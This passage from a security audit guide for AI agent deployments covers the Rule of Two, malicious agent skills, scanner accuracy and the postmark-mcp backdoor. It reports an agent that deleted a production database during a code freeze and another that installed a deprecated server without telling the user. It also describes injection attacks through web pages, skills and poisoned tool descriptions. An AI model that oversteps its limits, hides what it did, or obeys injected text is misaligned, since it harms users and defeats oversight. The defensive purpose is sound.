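Two published rules use these abilities as a test. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises people who combine tools from different suppliers to avoid having all three abilities together, which he calls the trifecta. He argues that a supplier can close a leak in its own product but can't protect a user who connects that product to someone else's tools.

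Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for instance by deleting a file or making a booking. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the deployer needs another reliable way to check them.

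The rules differ when an agent can do damage without sending anything out. Consider an office assistant with four tools from three servers:

| Tool | Brings in untrusted content | Private data or sensitive system | Sends data out | Changes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a web page | Yes | No | Yes, in the address it requests | No |
| Read a company file | If outsiders can write to the file | Yes | No | No |
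| Delete a company file | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send an email | No | No | Yes | Yes |

With all four tools, the assistant fails both rules. A web page could get it to read a company file and email the contents to a stranger.

Even without the email tool, the office assistant fails both rules, because its web tool can send data out in a URL. The travel assistant in Meta's example limits this risk by visiting only URLs that come from trusted sources, never ones the agent has constructed. With the email tool removed, the office assistant passes the trifecta test if it has the same limit and its chat window doesn't load outside images.

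The assistant still fails the Rule of Two. It reads web pages (A), has access to the company's files (B) and can delete them (C), so a hostile page couldn't steal the files but could make the assistant delete them. Without the deletion tool, the assistant passes both tests. It can still read web pages and files and answer questions about them, and an injection can at worst make those answers wrong or misleading. Meta counts misinformation in a response among the less serious results of an injection, and its rule doesn't address those.

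### Deletion

The trifecta is a rule about stealing data and isn't meant to catch deletion, so an auditor who used no other rule would miss a great deal. Security Boulevard reports that Noma found the ability to change state or data in 60% of the MCP servers and 57% of the skills it studied. That was the most common of the eight risky capabilities it looked for.

Security Boulevard also argues that the Rule of Two has failed in real incidents. In its main example, from July 2025, a hacker used a pull request to insert a prompt into Amazon Q's extension for the code editor VS Code. The prompt told the agent to wipe the user's files and delete resources in Amazon's cloud. Security Boulevard counts only two of the three properties in this attack because it didn't send data anywhere.

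That count leaves out half of property C, which covers changing state as well as communicating. Deleting files and cloud resources changes state, and those resources are sensitive systems, so an agent that acted on the hacker's text would have had all three properties. But the hostile text was inside the extension itself, which most auditors would have marked as trusted. With that error in the inventory's column for who can write, the agent would have passed the Rule of Two.

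The other example is an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools. During a code freeze, the agent deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records, though nobody had attacked it. Meta states that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, so this isn't a failure of the rule either. The incident is still a good reason to withhold deletion rights from an agent that doesn't need them, even if it reads nothing from outside.

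The Rule of Two leaves a gap for agents that have A and C but not B. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram of the rule, which labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". Suppose an agent reads comments from the public (A) and updates a company's help pages (C). Because the pages are public, an auditor might decide that the agent has no access to private data (B) and pass it. A hostile comment could still get the agent to delete the pages or add false instructions for customers.

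An auditor can close this gap by reading "sensitive systems" broadly, to include any system whose loss or alteration would matter to the company. The help pages then count as B, and the agent fails. This reading makes the rule much stricter, since a company would want to protect nearly anything it lets an agent change. It also makes the result depend on the auditor's estimate of the damage. This is close to Noma's recommendation that companies ask how much harm an agent could do if something went wrong, and limit its capabilities, autonomy and permissions accordingly.

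### Agents that need all three abilities

The more difficult objection is that these rules forbid many of the agents people want. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, look up earlier correspondence and send replies. Meta uses such an assistant, Email-Bot, to show the options:

| Ability to limit | How | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The assistant processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from new customers and other strangers |
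| Private data | The assistant runs without access to sensitive data, for instance in a test environment | Most of the reason to have it |
| Sending | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Replies to strangers without a delay |

For most offices, the last option limits the assistant the least. The assistant can still read everything and prepare replies, and the user reads each draft that would go to an outsider. The first option also protects less than it appears to, because a friend can forward text written by a stranger or lose control of an account.

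Human approval works only if people read what they approve. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Anthropic's usage figures suggest that about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users let their agents run with full automatic approval. Willison reports that auto mode, which lets Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code continue without asking about each action, has become the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An auditor should therefore check which mode the deployment uses rather than rely on a manual that describes an approval step.

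Users would probably pay more attention to each approval request if they saw fewer of them. If the assistant asks only before it writes to a new recipient or deletes something, the user might see three requests a day instead of fifty. Ordinary code has to decide when to ask, because a model following injected instructions could skip the request. The request should also show the full recipient address and text, since a summary by the same model could hide what the user most needs to see.

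Some agents need the three abilities at different times. Meta says that an agent can start by searching the internet without access to internal systems, then switch permanently to internal work with communication disabled. The switch has to be one-way because any hostile text from the first stage stays in the context. Under the Rule of Two, the program would also have to disable tools that change state, or a web page read in the first stage could lead to a deletion in the second.

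Starting a new session removes that text from the context, but saved notes and shared files can still bring it back. An auditor who applies the Rule of Two to each session separately has to label the session's memory and shared files by who could have influenced them. Otherwise, every session may pass even though the agent as a whole violates the rule.

If the deployer keeps all three abilities with no approval step, the audit should record that the path is open, the reason for accepting it, and the name of the person who accepted it. Anyone who later adds a server has to repeat the test on the full set of tools, because a server with a single ability may supply the one that was missing.

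## Installed skills: 238,180 packages and scanners that disagree

The fourth part of the audit lists the deployment's installed skills and MCP servers. An agent follows its skills by design, so a hostile skill author doesn't have to get past the model's training against injections in the usual way.

Many marketplaces scan the skills they offer, but comparisons of those scanners show that they disagree about most of the skills they flag. An auditor therefore has reason to be cautious about relying on the results.

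### How an agent loads a skill

Agent Skills describes three stages, which keep long instructions out of the context until the agent needs them:

1. **Discovery:** When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every available skill.
2. **Activation:** When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md file into its context.
3. **Execution:** The agent follows the instructions, and may run the skill's scripts or open its other files along the way.

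An installed skill's description can therefore influence the model even in sessions that never use the skill. Microsoft's *Agent Skills* describes the same staged loading, so auditors will also find it outside Anthropic's products.

A skill's instructions direct the tools the agent already has, and its scripts run with the agent's privileges. If the agent can read the user's mail and run shell commands, a skill can make it do both. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users think they are approving and what a skill does. The paper cites a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill advertised as a GIF maker could download and run ransomware.

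According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a skill can contain shell commands that the program runs before the model receives the skill, so the model cannot refuse them. An administrator can switch off these commands for skills from users, projects and plugins. A skill can also pre-approve tools, which lets the agent use them without asking until the user sends the next message. Even if the agent normally asks before running commands, an auditor still has to check whether any skill removes that step.

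### Where to look for skills

Skills can be in many places, and a search of the user's own folder will miss most of them. In Claude Code, the auditor has to check these locations:

| Kind of skill | Where Claude Code finds it | Who could add or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | The organisation's managed settings | Administrators |
| Personal | `~/.claude/skills/` | The user, and any program running as the user |
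| Project | `.claude/skills/` in the starting folder, its parents up to the top of the repository, and subfolders the agent works in | Anyone who can change the repository |
| Plugin | The plugin's `skills/` folder | The plugin's publisher |
| Added folder | `.claude/skills/` in a folder the user adds with `--add-dir` | Anyone who can write to that folder |
| Account | Skills enabled for the user's claude.ai account, which cloud sessions load | Anyone with access to the account |

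Older command files in `.claude/commands/` work like skills, so the auditor has to list them too. An entry may also be a link to a folder elsewhere on the disk, and the auditor then has to follow the link and record where the files are.

A project skill called code-review replaces Claude Code's built-in skill of that name, so a user who types the familiar command gets instructions from whoever wrote the project's version.

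Claude Code also watches the main skill folders and applies changes during the session. This is convenient for skill authors, but if the agent can write to those folders, a hostile web page could get it to add instructions that later sessions will load. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which malicious instructions made an agent insert new logic into a harmless skill. The researchers proposed making the skill folders read-only for the agent, which causes little inconvenience if people rather than agents maintain the skills.

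### What the skills list records

The list needs seven facts about each skill. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, illustrate a malicious skill that summarises CSV files, a simple format for tables. Its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. With invented details, its entry might look like this:

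| Fact | What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Full path, after following links | `~/.claude/skills/csv-summary/` |
| Origin | Marketplace, repository, owner and version | A GitHub repository listed on a marketplace, with the exact version |
| Content hash | A hash of each file, with its path | Three hashes, for SKILL.md, one script and one reference file |
| Scripts | Every script, and any command that runs before the model reads the skill | One Python script |
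| Remote addresses | Every address the skill reads from or sends to | One upload address, in SKILL.md |
| Tools | Tools the skill uses, and any it pre-approves | File reading and shell, with the shell pre-approved |
| Installer | Person or program, and date | An analyst, on 4 May |

A skill that summarises a local file has no obvious need for an upload address, so this entry would lead the auditor to the malicious step. A review of the script alone would miss that step because it is written in ordinary prose.

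A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. It lets the auditor check whether the installed files are the ones someone reviewed. The hashes have to cover the skill's whole folder, because important instructions can be in a secondary file that SKILL.md only mentions. To find duplicate skills, Yang and colleagues computed fingerprints from the files' paths and contents, leaving out the marketplace's metadata. An auditor can do the same so that the fingerprint changes only when the skill does.

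Remote addresses need their own field because a hash can't cover text that the skill downloads later. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report by the security company Snyk, describes one such skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents. The skill runs every few hours and replaces its own instructions when the site offers a new version, so the site's operator can change what the agents do.

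A benign skill that contains a remote address can also expose the agent to text written by strangers. Snyk found that 17.7% of the skills on the marketplace ClawHub fetched third-party content, such as web pages or social media posts. Each of these skills should also have a row in the inventory of input channels.

### Scanner results on two marketplaces

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study covered here, *Context Matters*. They collected 238,180 unique skills from GitHub and three marketplaces (ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory). They then compared the verdicts of the scanners that ClawHub and Skills.sh use with those of Cisco's Skill Scanner and a scanner they built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3. The table shows the share of skills each scanner flagged.

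| Scanner | ClawHub | Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.93% | Not used |
| VirusTotal | 36.20% | Not used |
| GPT-5.3-based scanner | 38.8% | 27.28% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.74% | 14.04% |
| Agent Trust Hub | Not used | 13.76% |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.69% |
| Socket | Not used | 3.79% |

The full range, from 3.79% to 41.93%, overstates the disagreement because it compares scanners on different marketplaces. ClawHub's skills may be riskier, since 44.1% of them contain at least one script, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere. But even on Skills.sh alone, the GPT-5.3-based scanner flagged seven times as large a share of skills as Socket did.

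All five scanners in the Skills.sh column checked the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, or 31%, but they rarely agreed on which ones:

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

Most of the flagged skills (72%) had a warning from only one of the five scanners, so a skill's result depends heavily on which scanner the marketplace uses. A lone warning may still be correct, because the scanners look for different problems.

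Counting by repository makes the figures look worse. If one flagged skill counts as a failure for the whole repository, 46% of the repositories on Skills.sh fail, as do 61% of those associated with skills that have more than 1,000 installations. A repository with 50 skills has 50 chances to trigger a false alarm, so an auditor should judge each skill separately.

Marketplaces also change their scanners. By the time Yang and colleagues studied ClawHub, it was using NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and a rule-based scanner of its own. Of the skills SkillSpector had assessed there, 45.8% received a warning against installation. People who see that warning on nearly half of skills will probably learn to ignore it. Two other marketplaces, SkillsMP and skills.rest, had no scanner, so the absence of a warning there is not evidence that a skill is safe. An auditor who records a scan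 result needs to include the scanner's name, its version and the date.

### Comparing flagged skills with their repositories

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many warnings were false alarms because scanners usually read a skill in isolation. For example, reading an access key and uploading files to a server looks like theft, but it may be the skill's purpose if the surrounding repository contains a program for publishing websites.

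To test this, they took skills that both the Cisco scanner and their own had flagged as serious, which gave 8,153 skill-repository pairs. They drew a random sample of 3,000 pairs and could download the repositories for 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with its repository's README and up to three other files, and judged whether the repository itself looked malicious.

Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. In about 72% of cases, the skill and its repository were at least moderately similar in subject. In a random sample of 20 flagged repositories, 18 were still available, and two researchers judged all 18 benign.

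This is good evidence that most of the warnings were false alarms, but the figure of 15 is probably less precise than it looks. It counts only skills that matched their repository when the repository itself looked suspicious. A harmful skill placed in an unrelated but respectable repository wouldn't be counted, and an attacker could also write a convincing README. The manual check was also small. Even if 15% of the repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would contain none about one time in twenty.

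The comparison began with skills that two scanners had flagged, so it can't show how many malicious skills the scanners missed. Nobody examined the 18,709 skills that all five scanners had passed. The results also don't apply to ClawHub, which Holzbauer and colleagues left out because its skills have no GitHub repository to compare them with. This gap is serious because attackers are known to have published malicious skills there.

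An auditor can still use this method for a skill that comes from a repository. Reading the README and a few source files usually takes minutes and often explains why the skill needs a key or a network connection. Holzbauer and colleagues had a model do this for less than one US cent per case.

### Repositories that strangers could take over

Holzbauer and colleagues also found a danger that a scan of the current files can't detect. Skills.sh stores no copies of its skills. Its installation program downloads them from their authors' GitHub repositories, and so does the one for SkillsDirectory. This leaves an opening when an author changes account names:

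1. The marketplace lists a skill under the author's old GitHub account name.
2. The author renames the account. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, so the listing keeps working.
3. A stranger registers the old account name and creates a repository with the same name as before.
4. The marketplace's listing now leads to the stranger's repository, and anyone who installs the skill gets the stranger's files.

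GitHub blocks the reuse of a repository's name if the repository had enough downloads before the change, but it doesn't protect those with fewer downloads. The researchers tested this by registering the abandoned account names and checking whether GitHub would accept the old repository names. They didn't create the repositories, and they kept the account names so that nobody else could use them.

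Seven repositories were open to takeover, affecting 121 skills. Skills.sh listed 77 of these and SkillsDirectory 44. Most had few users, with a median of 25 downloads on Skills.sh, but one had 2,032. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and so tested only repositories with at least five stars.

A takeover wouldn't affect an already installed copy unless the skill updates itself or someone reinstalls it. The auditor should check that the owner named in the list still controls the source repository, and tell staff to reinstall from a saved copy or an exact version. ClawHub distributes its own copies, which reduces this risk.

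### Flagged, vulnerable and malicious skills

Other studies report very different shares of dangerous skills, largely because they count different things. Liu and colleagues analysed 31,132 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. They define a vulnerability broadly enough to include malicious code, careless code and anything that could enable harm, such as access to more files than a skill needs. Their program looks for 14 patterns and sorts them by severity:

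| Most severe pattern in the skill | Share of all skills | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5.2% | Code that hides what it does |
| Medium | 8.1% | Sending data to a fixed outside address |
| Low | 12.8% | Installing a package without specifying its version |

Nearly half of the "vulnerable" skills therefore had only low-severity problems, which usually come from poor habits. Even a high-severity pattern isn't proof of an attack. Liu and colleagues reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand and found clear signs of malicious intent in 23. The program flagged 67.4% of security testing tools, which have to do things that look like attacks, but most of those the researchers reviewed appeared legitimate.

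Snyk's report comes closer to counting actual attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub in February 2026. They found a critical problem in 534, or 13.4%, and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. Eight of the 76 were still available when the report came out.

All 76 skills contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say the injection can prepare the agent to accept code that a person would reject. Some skills had installation instructions that led the agent to malware on another site. Others hid commands that sent out the user's data, or told the agent to switch off security settings.

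The count of 76 is a minimum because the team didn't have time to review every flagged skill. It includes copies of the same skill under different names, and one publisher had uploaded more than 40 skills that followed one pattern. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher figure from Cisco, which said in March 2026 that a single campaign, ClawHavoc, had placed more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, about a fifth of the marketplace.

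The studies' headline numbers answer different questions:

| Term | What the number counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (Holzbauer and colleagues) | Skills that at least one of five scanners warned about | 8,402 of 27,111 (31%) |
| Vulnerable (Liu and colleagues) | Skills in which one program found a pattern that could enable harm | 8,126 of 31,132 (26.1%) |
| Critical problem (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues) | Skills in which Snyk's scanner found signs of injection, malicious code or a suspicious download | 534 of 3,984 (13.4%) |
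| Malicious (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues) | Skills that a person confirmed as malicious | At least 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |

A skill for publishing a website could be flagged because it reads an access key, and could also be vulnerable because it installs a package without pinning the version, even though its author meant no harm. The CSV skill described above is malicious, but a scanner that reads only code would not flag it.

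A skill's popularity doesn't establish whether it is safe either. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SkillProbe* that more than 90% of the popular ClawHub skills they audited failed, whereas Snyk's scanner found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh. The two audits covered different marketplaces and used different tests. SkillProbe's first stage blocks a skill that fails any one of several checks. Snyk also warns that publishers can inflate download counts.

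### How well scanners detect malicious skills

SKILLLITE, published in September 2026, tries to reduce false alarms by comparing a skill's behaviour with its purpose. Ordinary code first collects suspicious behaviour from all the skill's files, such as network connections or hidden text. A small language model reads SKILL.md and lists the abilities the skill should need. The model then uses both sets of information to judge whether the behaviour fits the purpose. The model can run on a company's own computer, so private skills don't have to leave it.

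Ou and colleagues tested SKILLLITE and existing scanners on 157 malicious skills that other researchers had found on public marketplaces, and on 299 benign ones:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillWard | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 20.9% | 20.7% |
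| SKILLLITE | 73.7% | 4.8% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 81.5% | 26.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87.3% | 16.7% |
| Skill-Vetter | 89.2% | 23.8% |

SKILLLITE has the highest F1 score, at 0.807, but AI-Infra-Guard is close behind at 0.797. SKILLLITE missed 41 of the malicious skills and AI-Infra-Guard missed about 20. The better choice depends on how many skills need checking. In a marketplace with 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, SKILLLITE would catch about 74 and wrongly flag about 475, while AI-Infra-Guard would catch 87 but wrongly flag more than 1,650. An auditor with 20 skills would lose little time to the extra false alarms, so AI-Infra-Guard is the better choice there because it is more sensitive.

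The labels in this test are also open to dispute. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 malicious skills by hand and confirmed only 95. They reclassified 34 as benign and excluded the other 28, which were either unclear in intent or risky but not malicious. Some of SKILLLITE's apparent misses may therefore have been correct.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. Ou and colleagues gave most of the scanners the same small model as SKILLLITE, which makes the comparison fair but may understate what those scanners can do. Yang and colleagues got their best overall result from Skill-Vetter with a different model, Qwen3.6, which missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones across seven datasets. On the real malicious skills and their benign counterparts, AI-Infra-Guard's F1 score was 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4.

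Even a single scanner's results can vary widely between tests. Cisco's scanner, run without a language model, caught 7.2% of the malicious skills in Ou and colleagues' test. In its default configuration, it caught 91% of the 80 malicious skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' test but also flagged 33 of the 60 benign ones. The two teams used different skills and may have set different thresholds for a warning. A detection rate on a supplier's website is therefore of little use without the test set and the rule for counting a skill as blocked.

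Skills without code are still the hardest for scanners to judge. Attacks in these skills are written entirely in ordinary language and are the most specific to agents. On the real malicious skills and their benign counterparts, SKILLLITE's F1 score was 0.925 for packages in one programming language but 0.455 for packages with no detected code, where every other scanner scored even lower. This matters because 88.5% of the skills that Liu and colleagues analysed contained only instructions.

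SKILLLITE also doesn't run the skill, so it can't detect behaviour that appears only during use. Truong-Le and colleagues ran skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks dangerous actions and records the attempts. Their full system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of the 60 benign ones. With the same model doing the reasoning, adding the sandbox evidence to the skill's content raised the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.85. A sandbox run covers only some of what a skill can do, so it can miss an attack triggered only by a particular date or request.

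### Reviewing the installed skills

Most deployments have few enough skills for someone to read them all. The researchers who labelled skills for Liu and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each, so 20 skills would take five to ten hours. The auditor can save time by first removing the skills nobody uses.

To review a skill, the auditor compares its stated purpose with all the instructions in its files, including those in comments and secondary files. The skill's author or the person who installed it should explain any tool, file or remote address that the purpose doesn't account for. The auditor should also look for passwords and access keys. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials in public skills, which anyone who downloaded the files could have used.

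A scanner is useful as a second check, provided the auditor reads its individual findings as well as its verdict. Yang and colleagues found cases in which a scanner detected a malicious instruction but rated it too low to block the skill, or discarded the finding in a later step. Many false alarms occurred because the scanner flagged a sensitive operation that the skill needed.

An auditor can establish by reading a skill that it does what it claims, but such a skill may still expose the agent to prompt injection. If it fetches forum posts and pre-approves shell commands, a stranger may be able to run commands by writing a post. The auditor adds that path to the table even if every scanner passes the skill, and can often close it by removing the pre-approval or giving the task to an agent without a shell.

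## Installed servers: the Postmark package and changes after approval

The fourth part of the audit also lists the deployment's MCP servers. A server's publisher can often change it after approval. The agent may load a new release the next time it starts, and a server that the publisher hosts can change at any time. The auditor therefore needs to know what the deployment runs now and what would prevent that from changing.

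### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark sends email for other companies. Its MCP server, available on GitHub, lets an AI assistant send messages, use templates and track campaigns (The Hacker News, 2025). In September 2025, npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, offered a package called postmark-mcp. It was a near copy of Postmark's server, but a developer with the username "phanpak" published it.

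Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied every email an agent sent through it to an outside address. Dardikman (2025) reported this on 25 September in *First Malicious MCP in the Wild*, written for Koi Security, whose software had flagged the package as suspicious. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but that didn't remove it from machines where it was already installed.

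Postmark's notice confirms that the package wasn't an official tool, that the company had never published its server on npm, and that the back door first appeared in version 1.0.16, after 15 versions that built trust. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public database of malicious software, gives the same version.

The fifteen clean versions were probably all released within a short period. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious release. The download figures fit this. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, and Paubox gives a total of 1,643 before the package disappeared. At Koi's rate, a package available for months would have had many more.

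Nobody knows how many emails the attacker received. Koi estimated between 3,000 and 15,000 based on weekly downloads, but Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* notes that the real number may be smaller. Downloads are a poor guide because the total includes the harmless versions, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the package.

### What an earlier approval was worth

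Suppose a company had read the code of version 1.0.15, found nothing wrong and approved the server. If its configuration named that exact version, the malicious line would never have reached its machines, and the approval would have remained sound. If the configuration accepted new releases, the company would in effect have approved whatever phanpak published next.

Asking the user to approve each email wouldn't have helped. The user would have seen only the correct recipient, which the model filled in, and the server's code would have added the second one after approval. The agent's log of tool calls would have looked normal. A firewall that let the server contact only Postmark would probably have failed too, since a blind copy leaves through the same mail service as the original.

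The theft wasn't prompt injection, because no text misled the model, but it still belongs in the audit because the deployment let a stranger's code send the company's mail. The auditor can test for this kind of theft by sending a message through the agent and comparing the recipients in the mail service's log with those in the tool call. Postmark's notice also told users of the package to check their email logs.

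Checking whether Postmark published the package would have been easier. Postmark advises customers to avoid any package that claims to come from it but doesn't appear in its official documentation. Looking into the developer's reputation would have been less useful, since Expert Insights reports that the developer used a real name and had a public GitHub profile with several legitimate projects.

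An approval can be too broad even if the server never changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test by Ox Security, a security software vendor, in which a malicious server requested a harmless file from Claude Code and the user chose "always allow". The server then obtained a sensitive file without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour. An auditor who finds a server marked "approved" should ask whether the approval covers one call, every call to a tool, one version or all future releases.

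### Tool descriptions as an input channel

When an agent connects to a server, the host requests a list of the server's tools and puts their names, descriptions and schemas into the model's context. The model reads this text before it calls any tool, so the server's publisher can influence the agent even if the agent never uses the server's tools.

Models depend on tool descriptions to choose tools and fill in parameters. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hassan, 2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers and found a defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. More than half didn't state the tool's purpose clearly. Fuller descriptions raised the rate of completed tasks by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but made performance worse in about one case in six. Even a well-intentioned change to a description can therefore alter what an agent does.

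Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that a hostile tool description can make an agent leak private files. The researchers connected the code editor Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read private files on the user's machine, including login keys, and pass their contents in an extra parameter, which the agent did. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the parameter's full contents.

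In a second experiment, Invariant Labs also connected the agent to a trusted mail server. The adding tool's description now contained false directions for using the mail tool, and the agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack worked even if the agent never called the adding tool.

These experiments tested Cursor as it was in April 2025, so they don't show how often a current agent would obey such a description. They do show that the audit's table needs a row for the publisher of every connected server, because one server's description can affect how the agent uses another server's tools. A recipient check in the mail server's code would still have stopped these emails.

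A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a "rug pull". PolicyLayer describes another Invariant Labs demonstration, in which a server first offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. On its second launch, the server replaced the description with instructions for the agent to forward the user's chat history through a separate WhatsApp server. The method works against any host that saves the user's approval but doesn't check whether the description has changed.

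### The servers list

Ordinary software inventories tend to miss MCP servers. Many servers start through npx, a program that downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. A server started this way appears in no dependency file and doesn't register as an installed application, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). The auditor therefore has to read the agent's configuration on each machine and any project settings that can add servers.

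Sometimes an agent chose the server, rather than anyone in the company. The same article describes research by Glow Labs on coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of those sessions, the agent seems to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In one session, the agent looked the package up, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

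The list should contain six facts about each server. The last column shows how an auditor might have filled them in for postmark-mcp just before the malicious release:

| Fact | What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Who controls the package, and whether the service it connects to lists it as official | "phanpak"; absent from Postmark's documentation |
| Source code | Where the code is, whether it matches the installed copy, and whether anyone still maintains it | The npm package; Postmark's GitHub project is separate |
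| Exact version | The server's version, and a lock file for the packages it depends on | 1.0.15, no lock file |
| Where it runs | The user's machine, the company's servers or the publisher's | The user's machine |
| Credentials held | Every key or account the server can use, and what each permits | A key for sending mail through the company's Postmark account |
| Tool descriptions | The full text and a hash for each tool, with the date | One hash per tool |

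The first row would have been enough to reject the package, because the company didn't know its publisher and the package would have held a key to the company's mail.

The credentials row shows how much harm a bad release could do. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that Corelight, a network security company, examined an administrator's workstation in its own lab. Over one week, the MCP servers there connected more than 1,600 times to the firewall and ten other management systems. Any code that got into one of those servers would have had the same access.

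Each tool's hash should cover its name and schema as well as its description. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, the attack sent the stolen data out through an extra parameter, which is part of the schema. The auditor also has to keep the full text, because a changed hash doesn't show what changed.

### Pinning a version

Pinning a server means naming one exact release in the configuration, so that the program never picks a newer one by itself. Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* explains that in a line that starts a server through npx, `package@1.4.2` is pinned and `package` alone is not. A version range isn't a pin either. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* warns that attackers have published malicious code as small patch releases, which even a narrow range would accept.

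Even when a server is pinned, its dependencies may still change. The servers on Corelight's workstation were all pinned to exact releases, but one of them ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit. The program that started this server ignored the project's lock file, which gives the exact version and hash of every dependency, and fetched whatever the registry offered each time it rebuilt the environment.

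Corelight then looked at 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or build. The sample wasn't random, but it shows that following the publisher's instructions won't reliably produce a pinned server.

Corelight had more success with a stricter method. It installed five servers once from lock files with hashes, started the installed copies directly and switched off their update checks. The servers started 457 times over two weeks, and their package lists always matched those from the first day.

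A frozen server doesn't receive security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the ones the launcher would have fetched that day. A company that had frozen Anthropic's Git server in the autumn of 2025 would still have the flaws that later releases fixed. Someone therefore has to check for fixes regularly and update the pinned version. Bishop Fox, a security testing company, recommends reviewing each new version before switching to it.

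### Comparing with a stored baseline

A baseline is a saved copy of the tool list a person reviewed. On each later connection, the host or a separate program requests the list again, computes the hashes and compares them with the saved ones. Invariant Labs recommended this check in its April 2025 notice. Ten days later, it released a scanner that performs the check, described in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025).

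The whole procedure could look like this:

1. The auditor reads the code of one exact version, with its dependencies, and installs that copy.
2. The auditor starts the server away from real data, requests its tool list, reads all of it and saves the text and hashes.
3. At each connection, a program compares the new list with the saved one before any of it reaches the model.
4. If something differs, the program withholds the server's tools until a person has read the change.
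5. When the company wants a new version, the auditor repeats the first two steps.

A daily scan falls short at the third step. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a program that runs at 4 a.m. and reports new, changed or missing tools. It also searches descriptions for signs of an attack, and in a test it caught all 20 poisoned tools and flagged none of the 42 real ones. But a server that changes its description at 9 a.m. could influence the agent until the next scan.

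Pinning a server's version and comparing its tool descriptions catch different changes. In postmark-mcp, the malicious line was in the code that sent the mail, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the tool descriptions changed. If they didn't, comparing them would have found no difference, but a pin would have kept the new release out. When a server runs on the publisher's machines, the deployer has no version to pin, so of the two checks, only comparing descriptions is possible.

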